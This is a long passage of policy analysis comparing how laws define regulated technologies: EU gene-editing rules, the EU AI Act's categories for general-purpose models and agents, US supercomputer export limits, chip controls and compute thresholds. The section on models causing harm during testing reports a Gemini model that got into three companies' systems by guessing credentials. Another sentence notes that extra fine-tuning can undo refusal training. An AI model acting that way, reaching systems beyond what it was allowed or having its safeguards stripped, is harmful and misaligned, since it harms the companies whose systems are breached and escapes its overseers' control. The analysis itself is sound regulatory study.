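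Political reactions were divided. In Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, Jessica Polfjärd, who steered the law through the Parliament, called it a historic victory for farmers. A statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said the Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

The European Commission says the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, almost ten years after the Court's ruling. Until then, edited plants remain under the GMO rules. The Commission still has to decide what evidence developers must submit.

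### Process and product as triggers

The American rule of 1987 is largely based on technology, as the European definition is, although people often say that Europe regulates the process and the United States regulates the product. The 1987 rule applies only to genetically engineered organisms, and mainly to those made with material from a plant pest. Canada comes closer to a product-based system, because its rules apply to plants with novel traits however a breeder obtained them.

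| Organism | US rule | EU until July 2028 | EU from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize with a bacterial gene inserted by *Agrobacterium* | Covered until APHIS grants a petition | GMO | GMO |
| Wheat bred with radiation | Not covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Wheat with one small CRISPR deletion, made without a plant pest | Not covered | GMO | Category 1, once verified |
| Yang's mushroom | Not covered | GMO | GMO |

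The mushroom is still a GMO in the last column because the new regulation excludes fungi, on the grounds that scientists know less about edited fungi than about edited plants.

The two definitions give opposite results for edited wheat mostly because the European process test is broader. It covers artificial changes in general, so it could include a method that nobody had invented in 2001. The American test covers organisms made with particular materials, which developers stopped needing. A broad process test is therefore less likely to miss a new method, but it will probably also cover harmless uses and become hard to enforce if the method leaves no trace. The category 1 test is based on the plant's DNA, which reduces both problems, though an inspector still cannot tell from the DNA alone whether a plant that meets the test came from editing or ordinary breeding.

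The comparison is much less informative about safety. The two laws had different purposes, and neither the American plants that escaped review nor the European ones that stayed off the market provide a controlled test of what regulation prevented. The effect of the wording is also hard to separate from the effect of the institutions that interpreted it. APHIS applied its definition to the mushroom fairly literally, while the Court of Justice narrowed an exemption in light of its purpose. If the Court had followed its Advocate General, many edited plants would have been exempt in Europe from 2018 under the same directive.

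## The EU AI Act's draft categories and general-purpose models

The EU's GMO directive was seventeen years old when the Court of Justice had to decide how it applied to gene editing. The AI Act had a similar problem before it became law. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and its proposal had no suitable category for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. The EU did not adopt the Act until June 2024, so legislators could still change the text. They changed the definition of AI and the Act's treatment of general-purpose models.

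### The April 2021 proposal

The Commission expected AI to change. In its memorandum on the proposal, which appears in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), it called AI a "fast evolving family of technologies". It still defined an AI system partly by technique. Software qualified if its developers had used a method listed in Annex I and if it could generate outputs, such as content, predictions or decisions, for objectives set by people. The annex listed three groups of methods, the first two of which also appear in Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021):

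- machine learning, including deep learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which draw conclusions from stored rules and facts;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021) said the Commission clearly meant to "cast a wide net". Under the proposal, the Commission could also update the annex without a new law.

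The draft Act imposed few duties on a system just for being AI. The heavier duties depended on the system's intended purpose, an idea the Commission took from product safety law. A system was "high-risk" if it served as a safety component in certain regulated products or was intended for a use listed in Annex III. Those uses fell into eight areas, including hiring, education, access to credit and policing. The provider of a high-risk system, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name, had to manage its risks, train it on suitable data, document it and make human oversight possible.

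### A CV screener and a chatbot

The 2021 proposal for the AI Act dealt well with products built for one purpose, such as a program that learns from past hiring decisions to score job applicants by their CVs. A general chatbot of late 2022 met the same technical definition of AI but fell outside the high-risk category, which carried most of the proposal's obligations.

| Test in the April 2021 proposal | CV-screening tool | General chatbot |
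|---|---|---|
| Did its developers use a listed technique? | Yes, machine learning | Yes, machine learning |
| Does its provider intend a listed high-risk use? | Yes, selecting job applicants | No, the provider offers it for no particular use |
| Main duties | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight | Telling people that they are dealing with a machine |

The list of techniques still covered chatbots, which are a product of machine learning, the first item on the list, although a new method could have fallen outside it. The test based on use failed because it worked only if a provider built an AI system for a purpose it could name, as the maker of the CV screener can. The Commission's power to extend the high-risk list would not have helped much either, since it could only add uses within the eight areas, not a type of system such as a chatbot.

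An employer could paste a hundred CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for the best five. The applicants would face much the same risk of unfair rejection as with a dedicated CV-screening tool. Under the proposal, a company took on a provider's duties if it changed the purpose of a system already classed as high-risk, but the chatbot was not in that class. A regulator might have argued that the employer had put a new high-risk system into service, but the employer could hardly have documented how another company had trained the model.

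### Repairs in the Council and Parliament

According to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024), ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. But the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had already been discussing "general purpose AI systems" since November 2021. Its first idea was to clarify that offering such a system did not by itself bring the system under the Act.

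By the time the Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, the governments had changed their position substantially. They now wanted high-risk requirements to apply to general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes. The Commission would work out the details later, and a provider would be exempt if it excluded all high-risk uses in good faith.

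In June 2023, the European Parliament instead proposed placing duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", models that are trained on broad data and that other companies can adapt to many tasks. The duties would apply regardless of how the model was later used. The final Act kept this basic approach in a separate chapter, but renamed the models "general-purpose AI models" and lightened the duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

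A model is the trained component, and a system is the product people use, which usually adds at least an interface. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by whether their training used more than 10^25 operations, must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

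The same negotiations also removed the list of techniques, but for a different reason. Governments worried that it covered too much simple software. The Council's text kept machine learning and logic-based methods but dropped statistics, search and optimisation, while Parliament preferred to name no techniques. The final wording, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, covers a "machine-based system" that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings.

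### Whether the definition catches ordinary software

Almost every program is machine-based, and even a thermostat influences its surroundings. The word "may" means that a system need not adapt, and "varying levels of autonomy" excludes very little. Only "infers" is left to separate AI from everything else. Critics object that it is too vague to do this, because a spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales also infers a forecast from its input.

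The Commission says the Act does not cover every software application or automated decision-making system, a point it repeats in its *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules people have written. In separate guidelines on the definition of an AI system, first published in February 2025, the Commission also excluded basic data processing, simple predictions such as an average of past values, and some long-established optimisation methods. It conceded that some of these methods can infer but thought they did not go beyond basic data processing. These exclusions are sensible, but they do not follow from the word "infers" alone.

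A broad definition of "AI system" adds little work for providers of low-risk software. A sales forecast that counts as an AI system still has no high-risk use, so its provider has little to do. Narrowing the definition, meanwhile, can mean that similar programs are treated differently. If a personnel manager decides to give each applicant three points for a degree and deduct one for every year out of work, a program that applies this formula is outside the Act. A program that learned a nearly identical formula from old hiring decisions is high-risk, though both may reject the same people. The definition names no techniques, but it is still not purely function-based, because whether a program "infers" depends on how it works.

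### Which models count, and who becomes a provider

"Significant generality" is hard to measure. About two weeks before the model chapter was due to apply from 2 August 2025, the Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally qualifies as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video. An earlier Commission working paper had proposed a figure ten times lower, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

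The output condition excludes a program that only plays chess, however much computing went into it. The compute threshold is only an indication, and the legal test remains generality. A very large model that only transcribes speech should therefore fall outside the chapter, even though it produces text.

Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider under the guidelines only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification indicates such a change. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold. The thresholds are 10^23 operations for general-purpose models and 10^25 for those with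 systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model, and a recruitment firm then uses 10^21 to train it further on CVs. The firm would have to use 10^25, ten thousand times as much, to reach the one-third threshold for becoming a provider. Very few modifiers will reach it. A company that does become a provider has duties only for its own modification, so it does not have to reconstruct the original developer's records.

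This spares thousands of small firms, which is probably right for most of them. But a little extra training can change a model substantially. For instance, a modifier can use it to undo much of the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The underlying test of a significant change could still cover such a modifier, though the modifier would appear exempt under the indicative figure.

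The Act still covers the recruitment firm. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes an existing system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. This applies even to a general-purpose system that was not high-risk before, which closes the gap in the 2021 proposal. The firm can therefore have full provider duties for its CV screener but none for the model inside it.

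### Agents and their intended purpose

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing the steps and using tools such as a browser or an email account with little supervision. In September 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how the Act would regulate agents (Bertuzzi, 2025, *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act*). The first reply from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, left people wondering whether agents always count as AI systems, according to MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*.

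The European Commission has since taken a more definite position. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it accepts that the Act has no category for agents but considers the definitions of AI system and general-purpose model "sufficient to cover AI agents". The bans on harmful manipulation apply to agents, for example, and a model's autonomy and access to tools can count towards classifying it as a systemic risk. The Commission still calls its views preliminary.

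The Commission is surely right that the definition of an AI system covers agents. An agent infers how to act from the input it receives, and the definition mentions decisions that influence physical or virtual environments. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" misrepresents how agents work, since autonomy in computer science is not a matter of degree. That may be right about the engineering, but the phrase does not exclude any agent.

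In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but do not necessarily fall into its high-risk category. They argue that the Act rests on the tacit assumption that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, a fairly stable level of risk, and people with distinct roles who are responsible for it.

A café owner might tell a general office agent to keep the café staffed through August. The agent places an advertisement, reads sixty applications and invites five people to interview. It has done what the CV screener does, but its maker sold it for general office work and the owner never mentioned screening applicants. The agent chose that step itself, so it is hard to say whose intention made it a recruitment tool.

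*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that an agent's classification depends on what customers will use it for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable, because high-risk status depends on the area of application and not on the technology. This test covers an agent sold to hospitals for suggesting diagnoses, but it helps less with the café, where hiring was one of many things the agent might have done. For that case, *Mind The Gap* makes the stronger argument that a fixed "intended purpose" does not suit software that determines its own steps toward a goal.

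In May 2026 the European Commission offered a way round the difficulty in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A sentence in the terms of service does not exclude these uses if the provider's advertising or examples promote them. Under these guidelines, the café's agent would have been high-risk from the day it went on sale, and its maker would be responsible.

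Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this as "much-needed clarity". The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that it considerably expands the obligations for general-purpose AI. It also takes the opposite position to European medical device law, under which general software with no stated medical purpose is not a device. And it revives much of what the Council wanted in December 2022, this time through interpretation.

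The draft's main weakness is that it blurs the Act's legal distinction between intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies and places such misuse outside it, but the Commission counts a use as intended partly because it is feasible and foreseeable. A court might accept that a provider who advertises an assistant for "any task" intends it to be used for hiring as well, but it might not accept that silence about a use shows intention. The guidelines are still a draft and will not be binding even when final, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

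If providers respond by clearly excluding high-risk uses everywhere, responsibility could pass to the customer. The café owner might then have changed the agent's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. The owner would have to assess risks and write documentation, though it is hard to see what a café could usefully write.

### Models that cause harm during testing

A provider's duties can also depend on whether it has put its product on the market. In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that models had reached real outside systems during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a Gemini model that got into three companies' systems after finding information online and guessing credentials. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, but it is unclear how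 this power applies to a model that is not yet on the market.

The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. These positions are compatible if the maker later releases the model, because it can be required to have managed the risks all along, but they are much harder to reconcile if the model stays inside the laboratory. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, attributed the uncertainty to the Act being "product legislation", built around placing things on the market.

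Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. That may be true of models already on sale, but the powers he listed end with restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", so they do not address Gori's point.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, on 19 November 2025. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It left the definitions of AI system, general-purpose model and intended purpose unchanged and added no definition of an agent.

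The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. Legislators feared that the old wording covered too much. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The other new definitions concern the size of companies.

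The dates changed more than the definitions:

| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and on member states that had not set up the necessary authorities. The rules for general-purpose models, which were not in the 2021 proposal, were already due to apply a year before those for Annex III uses, and the delay widened the gap to two years and four months. High-risk duties will not apply to the CV screener, which the proposal clearly covered, until more than six and a half years after the Commission published the proposal. A screener already on the market by then can remain exempt until its design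 changes significantly.

The package also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended for this purpose. Under a new kind of test, it also breaks the ban by selling a system whose design, training or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider has taken reasonable measures to prevent it. An image generator can therefore fall under the ban for what it can produce, even if its maker never mentions nudity. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Legislators did not extend this test to the high-risk categories, where an agent's status still depends on its intended purpose.

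## Computing power as a legal threshold: from supercomputers to AI models

Whether the AI Act treats an office agent as high-risk can depend on what its provider intended, which can be disputed, but the Act identifies the most capable general-purpose models partly by the number of operations used to train them. Drafters like numeric thresholds because a company can calculate in advance whether a rule will apply to it, and an official can enforce the rule without judging anyone's intentions. The number only has to be roughly related to the legislature's concern, but that relationship weakens as computers get faster and cheaper. American export officials had this problem with supercomputers a generation before legislators had it with AI.

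### The MTOPS limit on supercomputers

During the 1990s the United States restricted exports of powerful computers to countries such as China, Russia and India, which might use them for weapons research. The rules rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996, an exporter needed a licence to send a computer of 2,000 MTOPS or more to a possible military user in one of these countries, or one above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian user.

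*Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, counts seven revisions of the limit between 1993 and January 2002, most of them in the last two years of that period. Together they raised the limit almost a thousandfold.

| Announced | New limit for civilian users in countries such as China (MTOPS) | Machines that officials had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Computers with eight Pentium chips, expected by July 2000 |
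| February 2000 | 20,000 | Mass-market processors expected within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Eight-processor computers expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Widely available computers, including linked personal computers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 processors, expected in early 2002 |

The government raised the export limits because it thought that computers below them had become too common to control. The threshold had started as a rough measure of how dangerous a computer was, but it became a rough measure of how scarce it was. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), the President accepted in a report to Congress that no limit could separate computers with significant military uses from those without. Machines rated at 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, for example, were powerful enough to design strike aircraft and develop sensors for finding submarines.

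That makes some sense, since a licence requirement achieves little if the buyer can easily get the same machine elsewhere. But GAO found that officials had never defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", and that American companies and their partners still dominated the market for more powerful computers.

### The desktop computer that crossed the line

In 1999 Apple began selling the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer whose 400 MHz Motorola chip was rated at 2,469 MTOPS. Apple advertised it as the first personal computer the US government had classified as a weapon. Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* quotes the ad's punchline, "As for Pentium PCs, well, they're harmless." The joke was accurate by the government's measure, since GAO rated the fastest single Pentium III available in October 1999 at 1,710 MTOPS. The 2,000 MTOPS threshold thus separated two home computers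 of the same year, neither of which the people who wrote the rule would have called a supercomputer.

Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes the result as a ban on sales in 50 countries, which seems too strong. Under the rules GAO describes, exporters could sell a computer of this speed to civilians in those countries without a licence, as long as they notified the Commerce Department of any sale above 2,000 MTOPS and no government agency objected. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999), which ran the controls, announced in August that it would raise the notification level to 6,500 MTOPS, but a statute made it wait about 180 days after a report to Congress, so exporters had to keep following a level that the government considered too low.

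The notification rule produced a lot of paperwork for few suspicious sales. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved 4,092 exports of high-performance computers to these countries. GAO estimated that only 141 of them, or 3.4%, may have been going to a sensitive user or use.

### Clusters and a failed forecast

The limit applied to individual machines, but engineers learned to link many cheap computers into a cluster that works on one calculation. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that clusters of readily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. Each computer in the cluster could be well below the limit and need no licence. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

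The MTOPS figures alone don't show how much clusters undermined the controls. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster did not match a stand-alone machine, but in 2002 the State Department argued that clustering had made the controls ineffective. Both could be right for different problems, since a cluster works best when a calculation divides into parts that rarely exchange results.

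By contrast, the increase to 190,000 MTOPS set the limit too high for the technology then available. The President's report predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies as producers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one by May. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which wanted the limit raised, and the Commerce Department had not done a formal study to check it. The new limit let countries buy machines they had found hard to build themselves.

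### Changing the measure

By then officials and manufacturers agreed that the unit, MTOPS, was as much of a problem as the limit. It counted the short, simple operations that cheap chips had begun to perform for sound and video. Counting these could overstate an ordinary computer's scientific performance by up to a factor of two. MTOPS also failed to distinguish ordinary computers from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and are better at some military calculations.

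In 2006 the government replaced the measure, after the 40 countries that coordinate export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to the change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes the new measure, which counts only high-precision floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a decimal point), in trillions per second, and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75, so vector machines reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and other machines at 2.5 trillion.

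The new formula was easier to calculate and closer to what regulators were concerned about, but they also had to raise its limit after Wassenaar meetings in 2009 and 2015. Officials can easily lose track of such limits. The 2006 rule mentions one provision whose limit they had "repeatedly overlooked" while raising others, and a minor control that still began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a chip from the 1980s.

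Controls on AI chips changed in a similar way within a year. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded set levels of both processing performance and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then made legal versions for China with slower interconnects, but officials thought these could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted chips. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* that it would replace the interconnect test with a test of performance density.

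According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the revised tests require a full licence for a data-centre chip if its total performance score is at least 4,800, or if the score is at least 1,600 and the density is at least 5.92. Density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip that scores 2,000 and has an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7, so it needs a full licence. If its area were 500 square millimetres, its density would be 4 and a lighter procedure would apply.

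According to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing*, the density test was meant to stop buyers from purchasing a larger number of smaller chips instead, which is the clustering problem again. Because the numerical limits alone would have caught many gaming chips, officials also added a test of intended purpose, which treats chips more leniently if their makers do not design or market them for data centres. CSET noted at the time that Chinese companies could still rent computing on restricted chips from cloud providers.

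### Counting the operations in a training run

The chip rules measure how fast hardware can work. Laws on AI models instead count training compute, the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), policymakers chose this measure because large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can deny people access to the chips, and operations can be counted. An algorithm or a copied data file has none of these properties.

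A rule of thumb gives the approximate total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a total of about six operations per parameter for each token the model learns from. The model performs about two operations to process the token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

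Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a little under two-thirds of the EU's threshold of 10^25. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold but below the American figure of 10^26. A developer chooses both quantities before training starts, so it can estimate in advance whether the model will cross either threshold. The formula is less reliable for later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which generating attempts for the developer to score also takes operations.

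Ansari points out that governments rely on the figures developers report and have no independent technical means of checking them.

### Four thresholds and their wording

| Law | What the threshold covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumes "high impact capabilities", and so systemic risk, above 10^25 floating-point operations | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
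| California's SB 53 | "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | Enacted 29 September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same phrase as California's | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The California wording comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York wording comes from IRMI, an insurance publisher. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. Both state laws could still face a federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 presidential order directing federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

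The differences in wording affect which models the laws cover. The EU's figure creates a presumption, which can be contested for a particular model. In California the figure is part of the definition of a "frontier model", so a model just below it is outside the law however capable it is. California also counts the computing power used in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", which stops a developer from treating each stage of training as a separate model. Its law applies to anyone who has started to train a frontier model, so it avoids the AI Act's uncertainty over unreleased models.

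California's text counts every operation equally, however short the numbers involved. That was one of the faults of MTOPS, but it does less harm here. Officials could learn little about a computer's value for weapons research from its operations on short numbers, whereas developers use such operations for much of AI training.

### Two drifts in opposite directions

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and Ansari reports a doubling about every six months, or roughly fourfold a year. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model quadruples its training compute each year. A model trained a year later would take 2.5 × 10^25 operations and pass the EU's threshold. One trained the year after would take just over 10^26 and pass California's as well. A threshold that only the largest developers reach when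 a law is adopted can cover many more companies within a few years, including some well behind the leaders.

Meanwhile, a given level of ability takes less and less compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of two to six each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations to produce today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years at the slower rate, still above the EU's threshold. At the faster rate it would take 2.8 × 10^24, below all four thresholds in the table. The compute needed falls at either rate, but the range is too wide to predict when any particular ability will drop below a threshold.

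Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, has a similar effect. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability, while its own training uses relatively little computing power. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) notes that the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a smaller model trained on a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

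The largest gap may be inference compute, the operations performed each time someone uses a model. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, played far better when it used extra compute to search through possible moves than when its trained network simply picked one. Language models can likewise reason at length before answering, or make many attempts and choose the best.

The 70-billion-parameter model performs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token at this stage. A hundred attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, take about 1.4 × 10^17 operations. It would take 45 million such problems to equal the original training run. A user can therefore get a much better answer with far less computing than the thresholds specify, and this computing doesn't count toward any of them.

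Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses heavy inference. These figures are illustrative, and the trade-off between training and inference must vary by task. A hundred attempts help a great deal when the right one is easy to recognise, as with a program that either runs or crashes, but less when judging an answer is as hard as producing it. Ansari also calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". This is a fair criticism of the word "determines", but training compute can still be a useful clue to capability.

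The two drifts can make a fixed threshold over-inclusive and under-inclusive at once, and raising or lowering it makes one of these problems worse. Ansari's paper on hardware cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. This would exempt the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, but any dangerous ability that had come to require little compute would then be even further below the threshold.

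Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If a legislature wants to watch the most advanced developers, the threshold should rise as they advance, but if it is worried about a particular ability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less computing power. California chose the first aim fairly openly. Its law is meant to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Export officials in the 1990s raised their limits without settling what the limits were for.

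### The threshold as a first filter

The best defence of a compute threshold is that it only has to determine which developers get closer scrutiny. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". With a threshold, most university laboratories and small companies need only a simple calculation of their training compute, instead of having to show that their models are harmless. Ansari also accepts training compute as a useful first screen, though not as a complete system of regulation.

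This defence is a strong answer to the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, provided that the duties it triggers are light. A developer loses little by having to publish a document it would have written anyway. The defence does not work for models the filter misses, because they get no further review. Hooker, a critic whom Ansari cites, argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. If so, the filter will miss some risky models, and the regulator will receive no reports that could alert it to them.

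### Capability, company size and inference

A law could instead test what a model can do. California already does this at a second stage, by requiring large developers above the compute threshold to explain how they will assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk partly by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A capability test measures the potential for harm more directly than any count of operations, and better algorithms do not make it obsolete.

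It would be a poor first filter, though. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a developer could not know before training whether the law would apply. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries, since a model that fails on one attempt may succeed within a hundred. Bommasani and colleagues note that there is still no rigorous science of AI evaluation. These problems matter less if the law first uses a simple number to narrow the field to a few companies with the money and staff to test thoroughly.

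Laws can also set thresholds for the developer instead of the model. California's heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that an earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. New York first defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million in total on compute, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments replaced this with California's revenue test.

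| Developer | Treatment under California's law |
|---|---|
| Trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, revenue of $5 billion | Must publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents |
| Trained the same model, revenue of $50 million | Must publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents |
| Largest model took 6 × 10^24 operations but uses heavy inference, revenue of $5 billion | Not covered |

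Revenue is easy to verify from accounts, and it does not shrink when algorithms improve. But a start-up with billions from investors and few customers would have little revenue, so it would escape the heavier duties in its first years. As the last row shows, California uses company size only in addition to compute, so its law does not cover strong models below the compute threshold. A law could instead drop the compute test and regulate any company that spends heavily enough on AI research. That would cover the third developer whatever mixture of training and inference it used, but it would miss a small team that got a dangerous result with little money.

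A compute threshold is harder to apply to inference than to training. A training run has a beginning, an end and one responsible developer, while inference consists of millions of requests from different people. A legislature would have to decide whether to add up the operations per answer, per customer or per model, and a high total might only mean that a harmless product was popular.

*Beyond Training* therefore considers other measures, such as having cloud companies identify large customers and keep records of use. Of the 20 mechanisms that Ansari reviews, 15 rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. The ratings are largely one person's judgment, although a second reviewer checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five. They also assume a cooperative provider, and Ansari rates none of the mechanisms as adequate against a capable government that runs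 the models itself. If someone downloads a model and runs it on their own hardware, no provider can keep records. Monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than counting the operations in a training run.

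## Which drafting choices lasted

A fixed limit on training compute can cover too much and too little at the same time. Most of the other definitions applied to these eight technologies covered too much or too little, but not both, and some hardly failed at all. Since most of the technologies came under more than one definition, we can compare how long different kinds of trigger last.

### Ten definitions that failed

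The table measures the wait for a repair from the earliest sign that a regulator, court or legislature had noticed a problem. Most of these definitions had probably begun to fail before then, which would make the actual delays longer than the table shows.

| Definition and trigger | Year | Capability shift | Failure | Wait for official repair | Who repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support exemption: a doctor can review the advice | 2016 | Language models that answer open questions | Unclear | No repair yet | Nobody, though the FDA has eased enforcement |
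| Medical device: intended purpose | 1976 | General chatbots that discuss symptoms | Arguably under-inclusive | No repair yet | Nobody, though the FDA is consulting |
| Model aircraft: hobby use within sight | 2012 | Camera drones that beginners can fly | Under-inclusive | 2 years | Congress |
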